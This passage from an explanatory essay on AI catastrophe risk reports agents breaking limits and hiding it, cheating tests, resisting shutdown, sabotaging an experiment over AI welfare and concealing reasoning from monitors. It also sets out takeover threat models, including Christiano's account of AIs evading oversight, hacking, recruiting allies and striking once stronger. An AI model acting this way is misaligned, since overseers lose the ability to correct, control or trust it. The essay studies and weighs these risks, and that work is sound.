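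This applies to failures that researchers can already measure. No benchmark covered an AI system secretly copying email after losing track of a document about fitness. A model could also learn to do well on the available tests without improving elsewhere, as partly happened with Sonnet 4.5. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that people and AI systems could miss the same mistakes and wrongly conclude that a model was safe, even if the AI systems doing the research are not trying to deceive anyone. This could happen because much of the work of making AI safe consists of vague tasks that are hard to check.

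### Resistance, hostility and consciousness

AI systems sometimes act against the people who run them. Agents have broken limits, hidden that they did so, and damaged real organizations. Some of them recognized the limits they broke. The evidence that AI systems resist being switched off is weaker, because it comes mainly from staged tests, and the resistance largely disappears when the instructions are clear. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alarm, and its agents had not tried to break out of their test environment.

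These cases show little sign of hatred. The agents in the July attack were pursuing a better score, and those at AISI were trying to finish a task. Perhaps the nearest thing to a grudge is a case described by Lynch and colleagues, in which an agent published a personal attack on the maintainer of a software library after he rejected its code. Even then, the agent was trying to change his mind. The models that said AI should enslave humans did so as a result of learning to write bad code. Developers would therefore gain little from trying to make a score-seeking machine less angry.

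None of these studies tested for consciousness, and their results can be explained without it. When Gemini sabotaged an experiment to protect another model's ability to withdraw consent, it was acting on an argument about AI welfare, which a system can learn from human writing without having any welfare of its own. The agents did show situational awareness. They worked out how their tests operated and recognized that some actions were not allowed, which helped them cheat.

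### What would settle the dispute

The two sides make different predictions, which researchers could test by rerunning the same agents under different conditions. If impossible tasks and vague rules caused the misbehaviour, it should mostly stop when the tasks are solvable and the rules explicit. AISI's results already fit that explanation poorly, since some agents broke the limits when they did not need to. If Christiano is right about training, agents should also cheat in unrelated kinds of work, and training against cheating should sometimes make it harder to detect but no less common.

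Researchers could use a similar test to find out why models resist shutdown, by varying how many maths problems remain when the warning arrives. A model that resists in order to finish the task should do so more often when more problems remain, while one that merely gives the earlier instruction more weight should resist about equally often.

The causes are harder to find from outside a company. METR wants independent investigators to have access to the models and their training data so they can trace an incident to specific parts of the training and find out whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. Some of this work is beginning at OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will study the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards high scores.

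*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, lists four claims that Apollo Research will examine at OpenAI: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. The last claim affects how far the evidence for the other three can be trusted, because if a model can plan subversion without showing it in its written reasoning, a clean record may only mean that nobody detected it.

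## Could a machine overpower humanity, and how quickly?

No AI system has come close to overpowering humanity. To do so, a system would have to be far more capable than today's, and that capability would have to give it power over people trying to stop it. Speed also matters, because Shah's confidence in precautions depends on gradual progress.

### Good's argument and its arithmetic

The British mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaker with Turing, argued in a 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, that machine intelligence could grow very quickly. He imagined a machine that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an intelligence explosion and expected it to leave human intelligence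 far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", he wrote, provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

Suppose the first generation takes 12 months to develop and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The times are 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and their total stays under 24 months however many generations follow. In general, if the first generation takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, the total approaches T / (1 − r) when r is less than 1 and grows without limit when r is 1 or more.

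| Time each generation takes | First 3 generations | First 10 generations | All generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as long as the last | 21 months | Just under 24 months | 24 months |
| 10% less than the last | 33 months | 78 months | 120 months |
| The same as the last | 36 months | 120 months | No limit |
| 20% longer than the last | 44 months | 312 months | No limit |

In the top row, the fifth generation takes about three weeks. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out that each turn of such a loop leaves people less time to check that a new model is safe before it helps to build the next one. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the industry's usual term for AI building better AI.)

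The table counts generations but doesn't show how much ability improves. If each generation also brought half as much improvement as the last, a machine that started at 100 points and gained 50 in the first round would never exceed 200. The top row also assumes that development time can shrink without limit. If no generation could take less than three months, the first ten would take 42 months instead of 24, and progress would settle at four generations a year. That would still be very fast, but not an explosion in Good's sense. A compulsory pause between generations would have the same effect. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

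### What speeds the loop up or slows it down

Each generation of machines arrives sooner than the last only if research speed grows by a larger factor than the work needed for the next improvement. If a new generation works three times as fast and the next step requires 1.5 times as much work, that step takes half as long as the previous one. If the next step requires four times as much work, it takes a third longer, and self-improvement slows down.

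Thorstad thinks the growing difficulty of finding improvements will probably prevent an intelligence explosion. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that the claim of an explosion is so extraordinary that it needs much better evidence than its supporters have given. Good ideas tend to get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. For example, economists have estimated that doubling the density of computer chips on schedule takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad also notes that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only roughly linear gains in performance, including in chess and weather forecasting.

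The chip example can also support the other side. Chip density kept doubling because the industry kept hiring researchers. A company whose researchers are programs can add more by buying computers, while the programs themselves improve. But Thorstad's evidence does show that AI has to become much better at research just to keep progress at the same speed.

His other main objection concerns bottlenecks. Speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the remaining time. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. If writing code is half of the work in AI research, making it eight times faster would make research about 1.8 times faster, and even instant coding would only double the speed. Thomas Kwa makes this kind of argument about Anthropic, though others at METR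 disagree with his assumptions. Researchers also have to choose ideas, wait for experiments to finish and interpret the results. Experiments use scarce computing power, and adding a million more programs to suggest experiments would not supply the chips to run them.

Christiano expects these limits to matter less than sceptics think. In his second Hinton Lecture, in Toronto in November 2026, he compared machine learning to mathematics, where he said AI had achieved more in October than the previous decade had brought. BetaKit (2026) reports his view that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, but also attracts far more money and attention. He also cited a test based on freelance jobs of about ten hours. AI systems completed fewer than 2% of them acceptably a year earlier and about 40% by the time he spoke, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI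 advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). Neither example settles the matter, because mathematicians can check a proof without building anything, and a freelance job comes with a clear description of what the client wants, which much research lacks.

### AI doing AI research

Anthropic has published the most evidence on how far the loop has already started. In September 2026 it said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each piece of it. The company had not found a sustained doubling in its pace of progress. The two findings are compatible, because if research consisted only of separate tasks, automating a quarter of them so that they took no time would make it only a third faster.

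The second finding was less certain than it sounded. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the same report, in which the company gave a central estimate just below two and added that the speed-up might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

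METR staff visited Anthropic from August to October to examine internal data and interview researchers. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on the company's own index of test scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Their best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

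The estimate has several weaknesses:

- The rise was only 1.4 times when METR counted models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two explanations that METR considered: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' are.
- The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look fast by comparison. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports both cautions.
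- Much of the change is visible only in models that Anthropic has not released. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone looking only at public models could still argue that there was one jump and otherwise no change in the rate.
- Outsiders can't check the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said that publishing it could help other developers go faster.

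Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal polls, estimating that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, but the bottleneck formula shows that they could be consistent with its own estimate. Making 55% of the work 12 times faster would double the overall pace if the rest did not speed up.

On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had now met its threshold of AI doubling the pace of progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, the company wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since one is about a single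 model and the other about where the research is going.

An explosion would require the pace of progress to keep rising because of the progress itself. A company that moves from one year of progress per year to two, and stays there, doesn't meet that condition. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it was not confident and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times. It also found that people still direct the research, mostly using AI as an assistant. According to a summary by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR's view is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but the pace could increase further by default.

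Anthropic is therefore probably in the early part of a feedback loop, which surprised some of the people who study it. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the July attack, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. There is no evidence yet for the later part, in which AI needs no human researchers. Amodei wrote on 30 November that today's AI cannot build its successor unaided but may be able to in the near future. Christiano puts the chance of sustained acceleration at about two-thirds, up from one half two months earlier, and says he has little confidence in the data.

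### What it would take to kill everyone

A machine that outthinks people still needs some way to affect them. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* says that AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown before it could defeat humanity. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts, judged that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control.

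The most detailed study of the extreme case comes from RAND. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon looked for a scenario in which AI could definitely kill every human. They began by hypothesizing that none existed, because people are so numerous, adaptable and widely spread. They considered nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate climate damage.

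| Route | Main obstacle to killing everyone |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Existing arsenals would probably leave many survivors, even after the effects on climate and harvests |
| Engineered disease | Isolated groups could survive, so the machine would have to find them afterwards |
| Damage to the climate | The machine would need industry on a large scale, and people could notice and stop it |

Vermeer and his colleagues could not show that any of these routes would certainly cause human extinction, but they could not rule all of them out either. Nuclear war looked the least likely to kill everyone. A disease might kill nearly everyone, but even one that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive. Unlike the other two, damage to the climate might leave no refuge anywhere if it went far enough.

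"On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence", a RAND report, concludes that a machine could threaten human extinction only if it aimed to do so, controlled important physical systems, persuaded or deceived people into helping while it avoided detection, and could keep running without human maintenance. Today's data centres depend on people who repair power lines, make chips and replace failed parts, so a machine that killed those people too early would soon stop working. Until robots can do these jobs, a machine that plans well has a strong reason to keep many people alive.

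The condition that a machine must aim to exterminate people is also hard to meet. The agents in the 2026 incidents were trying to complete tasks, and none of them tried to exterminate anyone. But a machine could kill people as a side effect of doing something else, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear, and a malicious person could deliberately give a machine the aim of extermination.

Some specialists think this kind of study directs attention to the wrong place. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, made this case with Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker in *Mind the Gap* (2024). They argued that the focus on AI helping to build hypothetical weapons of mass destruction had crowded out discussion of military systems that already use AI for surveillance and choosing targets. This is a good reason to doubt AI companies' priorities, but it is less reassuring about a takeover,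 because a machine that armies have already connected to their weapons has one fewer obstacle to overcome.

Causing extinction, which is RAND's test, would also be much harder than taking over, because a takeover need not kill everyone. A plague that left 800,000 survivors would not cause extinction, but those survivors would be unable to govern the machines.

### How Christiano thinks a takeover might unfold

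Christiano's lectures discuss takeover rather than extinction. He says that after a takeover, anyone who tried to stop the machines, including an American president, would have as little success as one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano and Wiblin add that Christiano thinks an out-of-control swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as next year, and might succeed.

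His account begins with systems far more capable than those in the July incident doing the same kind of cheating. They come to see people as the main obstacle and look for ways to reduce the risk of interference. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) quotes him as saying that such systems would prefer that people be distracted, or that the things they rely on be hacked or manipulated. The systems might take control of the company, spread across the internet, absorb other companies and recruit human allies, each gain making the next easier.

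Christiano thinks AI would have advantages in hacking, politics and persuasion, operating drones and robots, and developing new weapons. He said that if the next four years resemble the period since 2018, there could also be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think much faster. A machine could use some of these advantages without a body. It could hack over a network connection, and people who believe they are serving their own cause could do physical work for it.

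Christiano gives several reasons why such a system might be hard to switch off. Companies and countries that gave up their AI would be at a disadvantage against others that kept theirs. AI systems could also set people with conflicting goals against each other. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) quotes Christiano's example of a government that takes drastic action to reassert control. Christiano says "It's going to be very unclear what is happening", and an ordinary person might not know whether AI was causing the emergency or whether the government or the technology companies were abusing AI.

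Theft could make stopping even harder. In an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Christiano argues that AI companies could not keep a very powerful model secure while they delayed its use. If another country stole the model, a developer that saw its own system going wrong would have to choose between continuing and letting a rival go ahead.

The size of one AI system's lead over others also matters. If many systems are about equally capable, the ones that remain under human control can help people resist the others. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Those gaps are modest at the usual pace of progress, but Christiano thinks that AI could make ten years of progress in one. At that rate, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of ordinary progress. An intelligence explosion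 would make it much easier for one system to overpower the rest, though not if the others were all misaligned in the same way, since they might then cooperate.

The hardest step to believe is the one from cheating inside a company to ruling the world. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) calls this escalation a key point on which many people probably disagree with Christiano, and lists ways it might stop. An agent could lose interest once it had its high score or decide that the risk was too great, or people could notice the problem while it was still easy to fix. The reply is that a score gained by cheating is safe only as long as nobody corrects it, so the agent may want to control whoever could do that. As in the off-switch calculation, the answer depends on the agent's chances of success. An agent that can fool one company's monitoring does better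 by stopping there if any move beyond the company would probably expose it.

Physical power is another weak point in the argument for a rapid takeover. Christiano believes that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be beyond human control, because it would learn quickly from real-world experience. That is plausible for software and persuasion, but factories, power stations and armies of robots take time to build however clever the designer is, and people would have to build many of them. Companies may build them anyway because the robots are profitable, and a machine would then only need to take them over.

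### Why a long war is the least likely version

In the *Terminator* films, people and machines fight for decades. Such a long war is unlikely because it requires two sides of similar strength, and a machine would probably be either much weaker than humanity or much stronger. A weak machine that attacked people would lose quickly, since its operators could cut off its power and armies could destroy its computers. A very strong one would win quickly, or would already control so much that it had no need to fight.

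A war between people and a machine could last only while the two were closely matched, and the faster AI improves, the shorter that period is. If people can easily defeat a machine with less than half their strength, and a machine with more than twice their strength can easily defeat them, the period lasts for two doublings of the machine's relative strength. That is six years if relative strength doubles every three years, and two months if it doubles every month. A machine that plans well would also avoid starting a war during this period, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, because waiting would turn an uncertain war into a nearly certain victory.

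A speaker in a podcast transcript on Metacast compares a machine takeover to chess. Strong players improve their position first and use it to capture pieces later, and a person can be sure of losing to a chess program without being able to predict its moves. Similarly, a machine might first get into computer systems, gain control of robots and bargain with human factions. People might see each of these steps as an ordinary crime, a business deal or a political quarrel. Yudkowsky has described such a contest ending with everyone dying at about the same moment, without a war. Unlike a bloodless seizure of power, that would require killing on a scale that RAND's researchers found very hard to achieve.

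A long war is still possible in a few cases. A machine that expects its developers to retrain it, or a rival to overtake it, may attack before it is ready. Progress might also stall when machines and people are about equal. If several countries had powerful AI, machines could fight on both sides of a war that people had started but were less and less able to direct.

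## Have people taken precautions so far?

A machine can overpower humanity only if people build it and leave it room to act. According to the precaution argument, people will stop in time if they notice the danger, can act, have an interest in acting and choose measures that work. The best-known precedent for such precautions comes from biology.

### A pause before anyone was hurt

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. Nobody had fallen ill and no law required anyone to stop, but researchers appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference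 centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter rules for experiments judged riskier. The rules combined physical barriers with weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants. It later relaxed them when the experiments turned out to be safer than scientists had feared.

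Asilomar shows that people who stand to gain from research can stop it before it does any harm. AI developers are in a harder position. Many of the biologists depended on public grants, so the government could easily enforce the rules, whereas private investors fund most leading AI models and a company that delays can lose customers. The biologists also knew which experiments they wanted to avoid, while AI developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. An AI might also try to escape from the laboratory, which a weakened bacterium would not do. Since the experiments proved fairly safe, Asilomar is better evidence that scientists can keep to a pause than that a pause can prevent a disaster.

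### OpenAI's pauses

Anthropic weakened its safety policy in February 2026. The policy had committed the company to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Its reasoning resembles the two-developer example, in which a developer that pauses alone loses more than it gains.

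In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents had also hacked four services that OpenAI did not name. Smaller training runs and work on products continued, but the largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. Anthropic also paused some training that month after incidents involving its own models.

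OpenAI was responding to more than past damage when it paused a major training run, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Early evidence also suggested that Astra, a model it was developing, might reach the level of hacking ability that the company classes as critical. OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly and extended automatic monitoring to more of its models' work. The company, which had needed days to notice anything suspicious in July, now expects staff to pause an activity if they receive an alert about a serious breach and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false.

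The new measures did not prevent another breach. In September a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes how the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed them, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October, but disclosed this only on 23 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

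It is unclear how well the repairs work. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another organization that studies AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified the fixes. OpenAI's monitoring did catch the agent that wrote the email-copying scripts in October.

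In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits. Pinker expects engineers to do this kind of testing. But the July agents did their damage during a test, so a company can lose control of a model it hasn't released.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*, cites more than two dozen sources who said the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, the sources described internal models that concealed how they reached an answer or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Some wanted the companies to stop training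 new models. An Anthropic spokesperson agreed that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The sources are anonymous and outsiders can't check what they saw, but it matters that people close to the models see a danger and don't feel able to stop the work.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and that no security incident prompted it. Amodei said the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. This is the clearest case so far of an AI company slowing down before harm. The delay came nine months after Anthropic had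 given itself permission to continue when rivals were close, so a company's formal pledges may be a poor guide to what it does.

UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that during the pause, dozens of Anthropic engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to compliance, safety and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees are following. The company says it has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller-scale research continues, however, and Amodei acknowledges that it will make up for some of the lost time.

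Readers of the post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, disagreed about how much Anthropic sacrificed by pausing. One wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that faking such a public claim would be risky because an employee would probably expose it. A third pointed out that OpenAI had also lost time that autumn. If so, the pause set Anthropic back less relative to OpenAI than it would have if only Anthropic had slowed down.

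If the delay stopped all of Anthropic's progress for six weeks of a year, and the company otherwise kept to the doubled pace that METR estimated, the year would still bring about 1.8 times as much progress as a year at the old pace (2 × 46/52). The delay might matter more than this rough calculation suggests if it comes just before a dangerous model, because the company can use the weeks to prepare for that model.

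Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The wait adds at most 8% to development time if a generation of models takes six months to develop, but would add nearly half if AI cut that to one month. A fixed wait therefore slows development most when development is fastest, which is when people have the least time to check each model.

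### What caution has cost

The companies say these steps were expensive. OpenAI's stricter standards caused "significant costs and delays to frontier research", in Help Net Security's words, and its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says the company's September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it increasingly makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Neither company has published a figure for lost revenue, so outsiders can't tell how large a loss either was willing to bear.

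Investors do not seem to have punished Anthropic for its caution. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, less than two weeks after the largest stock market flotation on record. Six days earlier, when Mills reported the employees' fears, the shares had fallen below their initial price in early trading. Two days of share prices are weak evidence, since other news may have moved them. But if investors came to see caution as good for business, developers would find it easier to slow down.

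Amodei thinks competition for staff already has a similar effect. He asks recruits who joined because of one of Anthropic's safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but objects that Anthropic also has to race towards superintelligence to stay influential, which pushes others to race. Good practices can spread this way if they make a company more attractive without slowing it much. A long pause is less likely to spread this way, because ambitious researchers might leave for a company still training models.

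### Calls for someone else to act

Much of what AI developers did in 2026 was ask for restraint that would apply to everyone. Amodei argued for binding rules in June, before the attack on Hugging Face. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* portrays political institutions as very slow.

In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They said the world lacked the technical and political means to slow automated AI research, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Their reason was that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The signatories presumably want to live as much as anyone does, so the statement is evidence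 that the wish to survive does not by itself stop developers from racing.

On 12 September Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, and within nine hours the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) identifies competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as the main obstacles to slowing down. Trump said later in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". OpenAI did postpone its stock market flotation beyond 2026 while it worked on safety. On 29 September the companies signed an accord at the White House promising internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

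Two months later the same companies were asking again. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reposted Axios article, reports that eleven weeks had passed since Amodei's first essay without new laws or real enforcement. His second essay proposed a federal law that would require risk assessments and independent audits, put outside evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training or releases. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, supported a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

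OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold, and at the first one they would have to show that people could still monitor the model. To set the thresholds, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

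perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of ln pᵢ)

N is the number of pieces of text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. If the probability is always 1/4, the perplexity is 4, so lower is better. Developers could compare perplexity across models if they all used the same text and divided it up the same way. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks, including harmful ones, without making it better at predicting text. A limit based mainly on perplexity could therefore miss the kind of training that Christiano blames for the July attack. OpenAI also doesn't say who would enforce the limits.

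David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the firms that asked for them. He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed cost of audits, but the many firms that make small custom models can't. A $10 million audit would hardly matter to a company with $50 billion in revenue, but it would ruin one with $5 million. His objection is strong against rules that apply to every model, but much weaker against rules that cover only models that advance the frontier, because few companies can afford to train those. A rule can also be needed by the public even if a company profits from it.

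Even the companies that ask for a slowdown do not want to stop. Amodei calls a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Zvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company. His answer would help show whether Anthropic would continue even if its rivals stopped.

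Christiano joined the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI to try to change the company from inside. The OpenAI Foundation also appointed him to its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across the company and can halt a release. In a personal statement, he wrote that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He thought developers could do a lot on their own, including slowing down, but that reaching an acceptable level of risk would require coordination within and between countries. He asked the public to judge OpenAI by behaviour that outsiders could verify. Because of the appointment, he will take no further part in evaluating models in his job as an adviser to the US government.

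### Rules with legal force

Some precautions are legally binding. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the European Union's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois has also passed a law. The European act dates from 2024 and New York's legislature first passed its bill in 2025, both before the July attack.

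These laws regulate the development of AI more than its speed, and a company can satisfy a disclosure rule without becoming safer. Zvi says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law, SB 53, while keeping a separate policy as its real one. He also worries that any company could write a risk report that satisfied the rules but revealed little. Auditors would help only if they could see enough to contradict the report. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised evaluators employee-level access, but he thinks they have not fully kept the promise, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

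Countries have taken fewer precautions jointly. The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue about advanced AI and set up a channel for discussing incidents. The agreement could stop an accident from turning into a conflict, but it doesn't commit either country to slowing AI development.

### Early or late, binding or voluntary

| Step | What prompted it | Legally binding | Cost to the companies |
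|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | The July attack and a forecast about Astra | No | Research delays and extra computing |
| OpenAI's September pause | Another breach | No | 11 days, partly offset by security work |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | No | Sales of the model |
| White House accord | Public alarm and the companies' own appeals | No | Little so far |
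| Anthropic's November delay | A decision to raise its own standards | No | At least six weeks of pretraining |
| EU and New York laws | Concern before the July attack | Yes, New York's from January 2027 | Paperwork, and fines for violations |

The pauses in this record were all voluntary, and none of the binding measures requires one. A developer can end a pause whenever it likes, as OpenAI did weeks before telling the public. A law that let regulators stop a training run would make pauses enforceable, but Congress has not passed one.

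On the favourable reading, events so far support the precaution argument. OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work twice in two months and withheld a product. Anthropic then slowed down without waiting for another incident, as would be expected if people were learning from small failures, as Shah predicts. Competitors who rarely agree asked for common rules. Other professions have also reacted early. When Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind future encryption standards, cryptographers set up an emergency review group, even though the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power.

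The same events can also be read unfavourably. OpenAI secured its research systems properly only after its agents had broken into another company, and the September breach followed within weeks. Both pauses were short, and other work continued during them. Anthropic weakened its pledge when competition was the more pressing concern, and both companies still intend to build far more capable systems. Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, told Huamani and Chan that people tolerate significant failures in AI that they would never accept from an airline.

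People have been willing to react to problems, as the favourable reading holds, but their reactions have achieved little so far, as the unfavourable reading holds. Developers have changed their practices within weeks for fear of visible failures. However, no leading developer has yet accepted being overtaken out of such fear, nor has the American government restricted a leading developer because of it. The systems involved in incidents so far also left plenty of traces, so precautions have not been tested against a machine that hides its aims well.

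### What the next few years could show

An early test will come in January, when Anthropic has to decide whether its security and alignment are good enough to begin pretraining. Amodei has promised to extend the delay if they are not. If the company extended it while a rival was releasing a better model, that would be strong evidence that a company can remain cautious under competition. Starting on time would prove little unless outsiders could check that the security and alignment work was complete.

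The argument would also gain support if governments used their powers before a disaster, for example by blocking a model that had failed a safety test, and if developers let independent reviewers verify their fixes before resuming training. Incidents should also become rarer relative to the work agents do. If agents did ten times as much work and caused twice as many incidents, the rate would have fallen by 80%, though journalists would report an increase. Reviewers would also have to look for hidden failures, because a falling rate could mean that agents had become better at avoiding detection.

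This view would be weaker if a model failed a developer's own safety tests and the developer knowingly trained or released it anyway because a competitor was about to do the same. It would also be weaker if there were a series of similar breaches, and developers paused briefly after each one and then returned to their previous pace.

A few years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that precautions work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of a catastrophe over three years is 1% if precautions work and 5% if they don't. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should be only about 51% confident that the precautions work after three years without a catastrophe (0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95)).

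## How likely experts and the public judge each scenario

In 2009 a panel of leading computer scientists was sceptical that people would lose control of intelligent machines on a large scale. Many experts now take the danger much more seriously, but they disagree widely about how likely it is. Most surveys cover the outcome but not how it would come about.

### The panel of 2009

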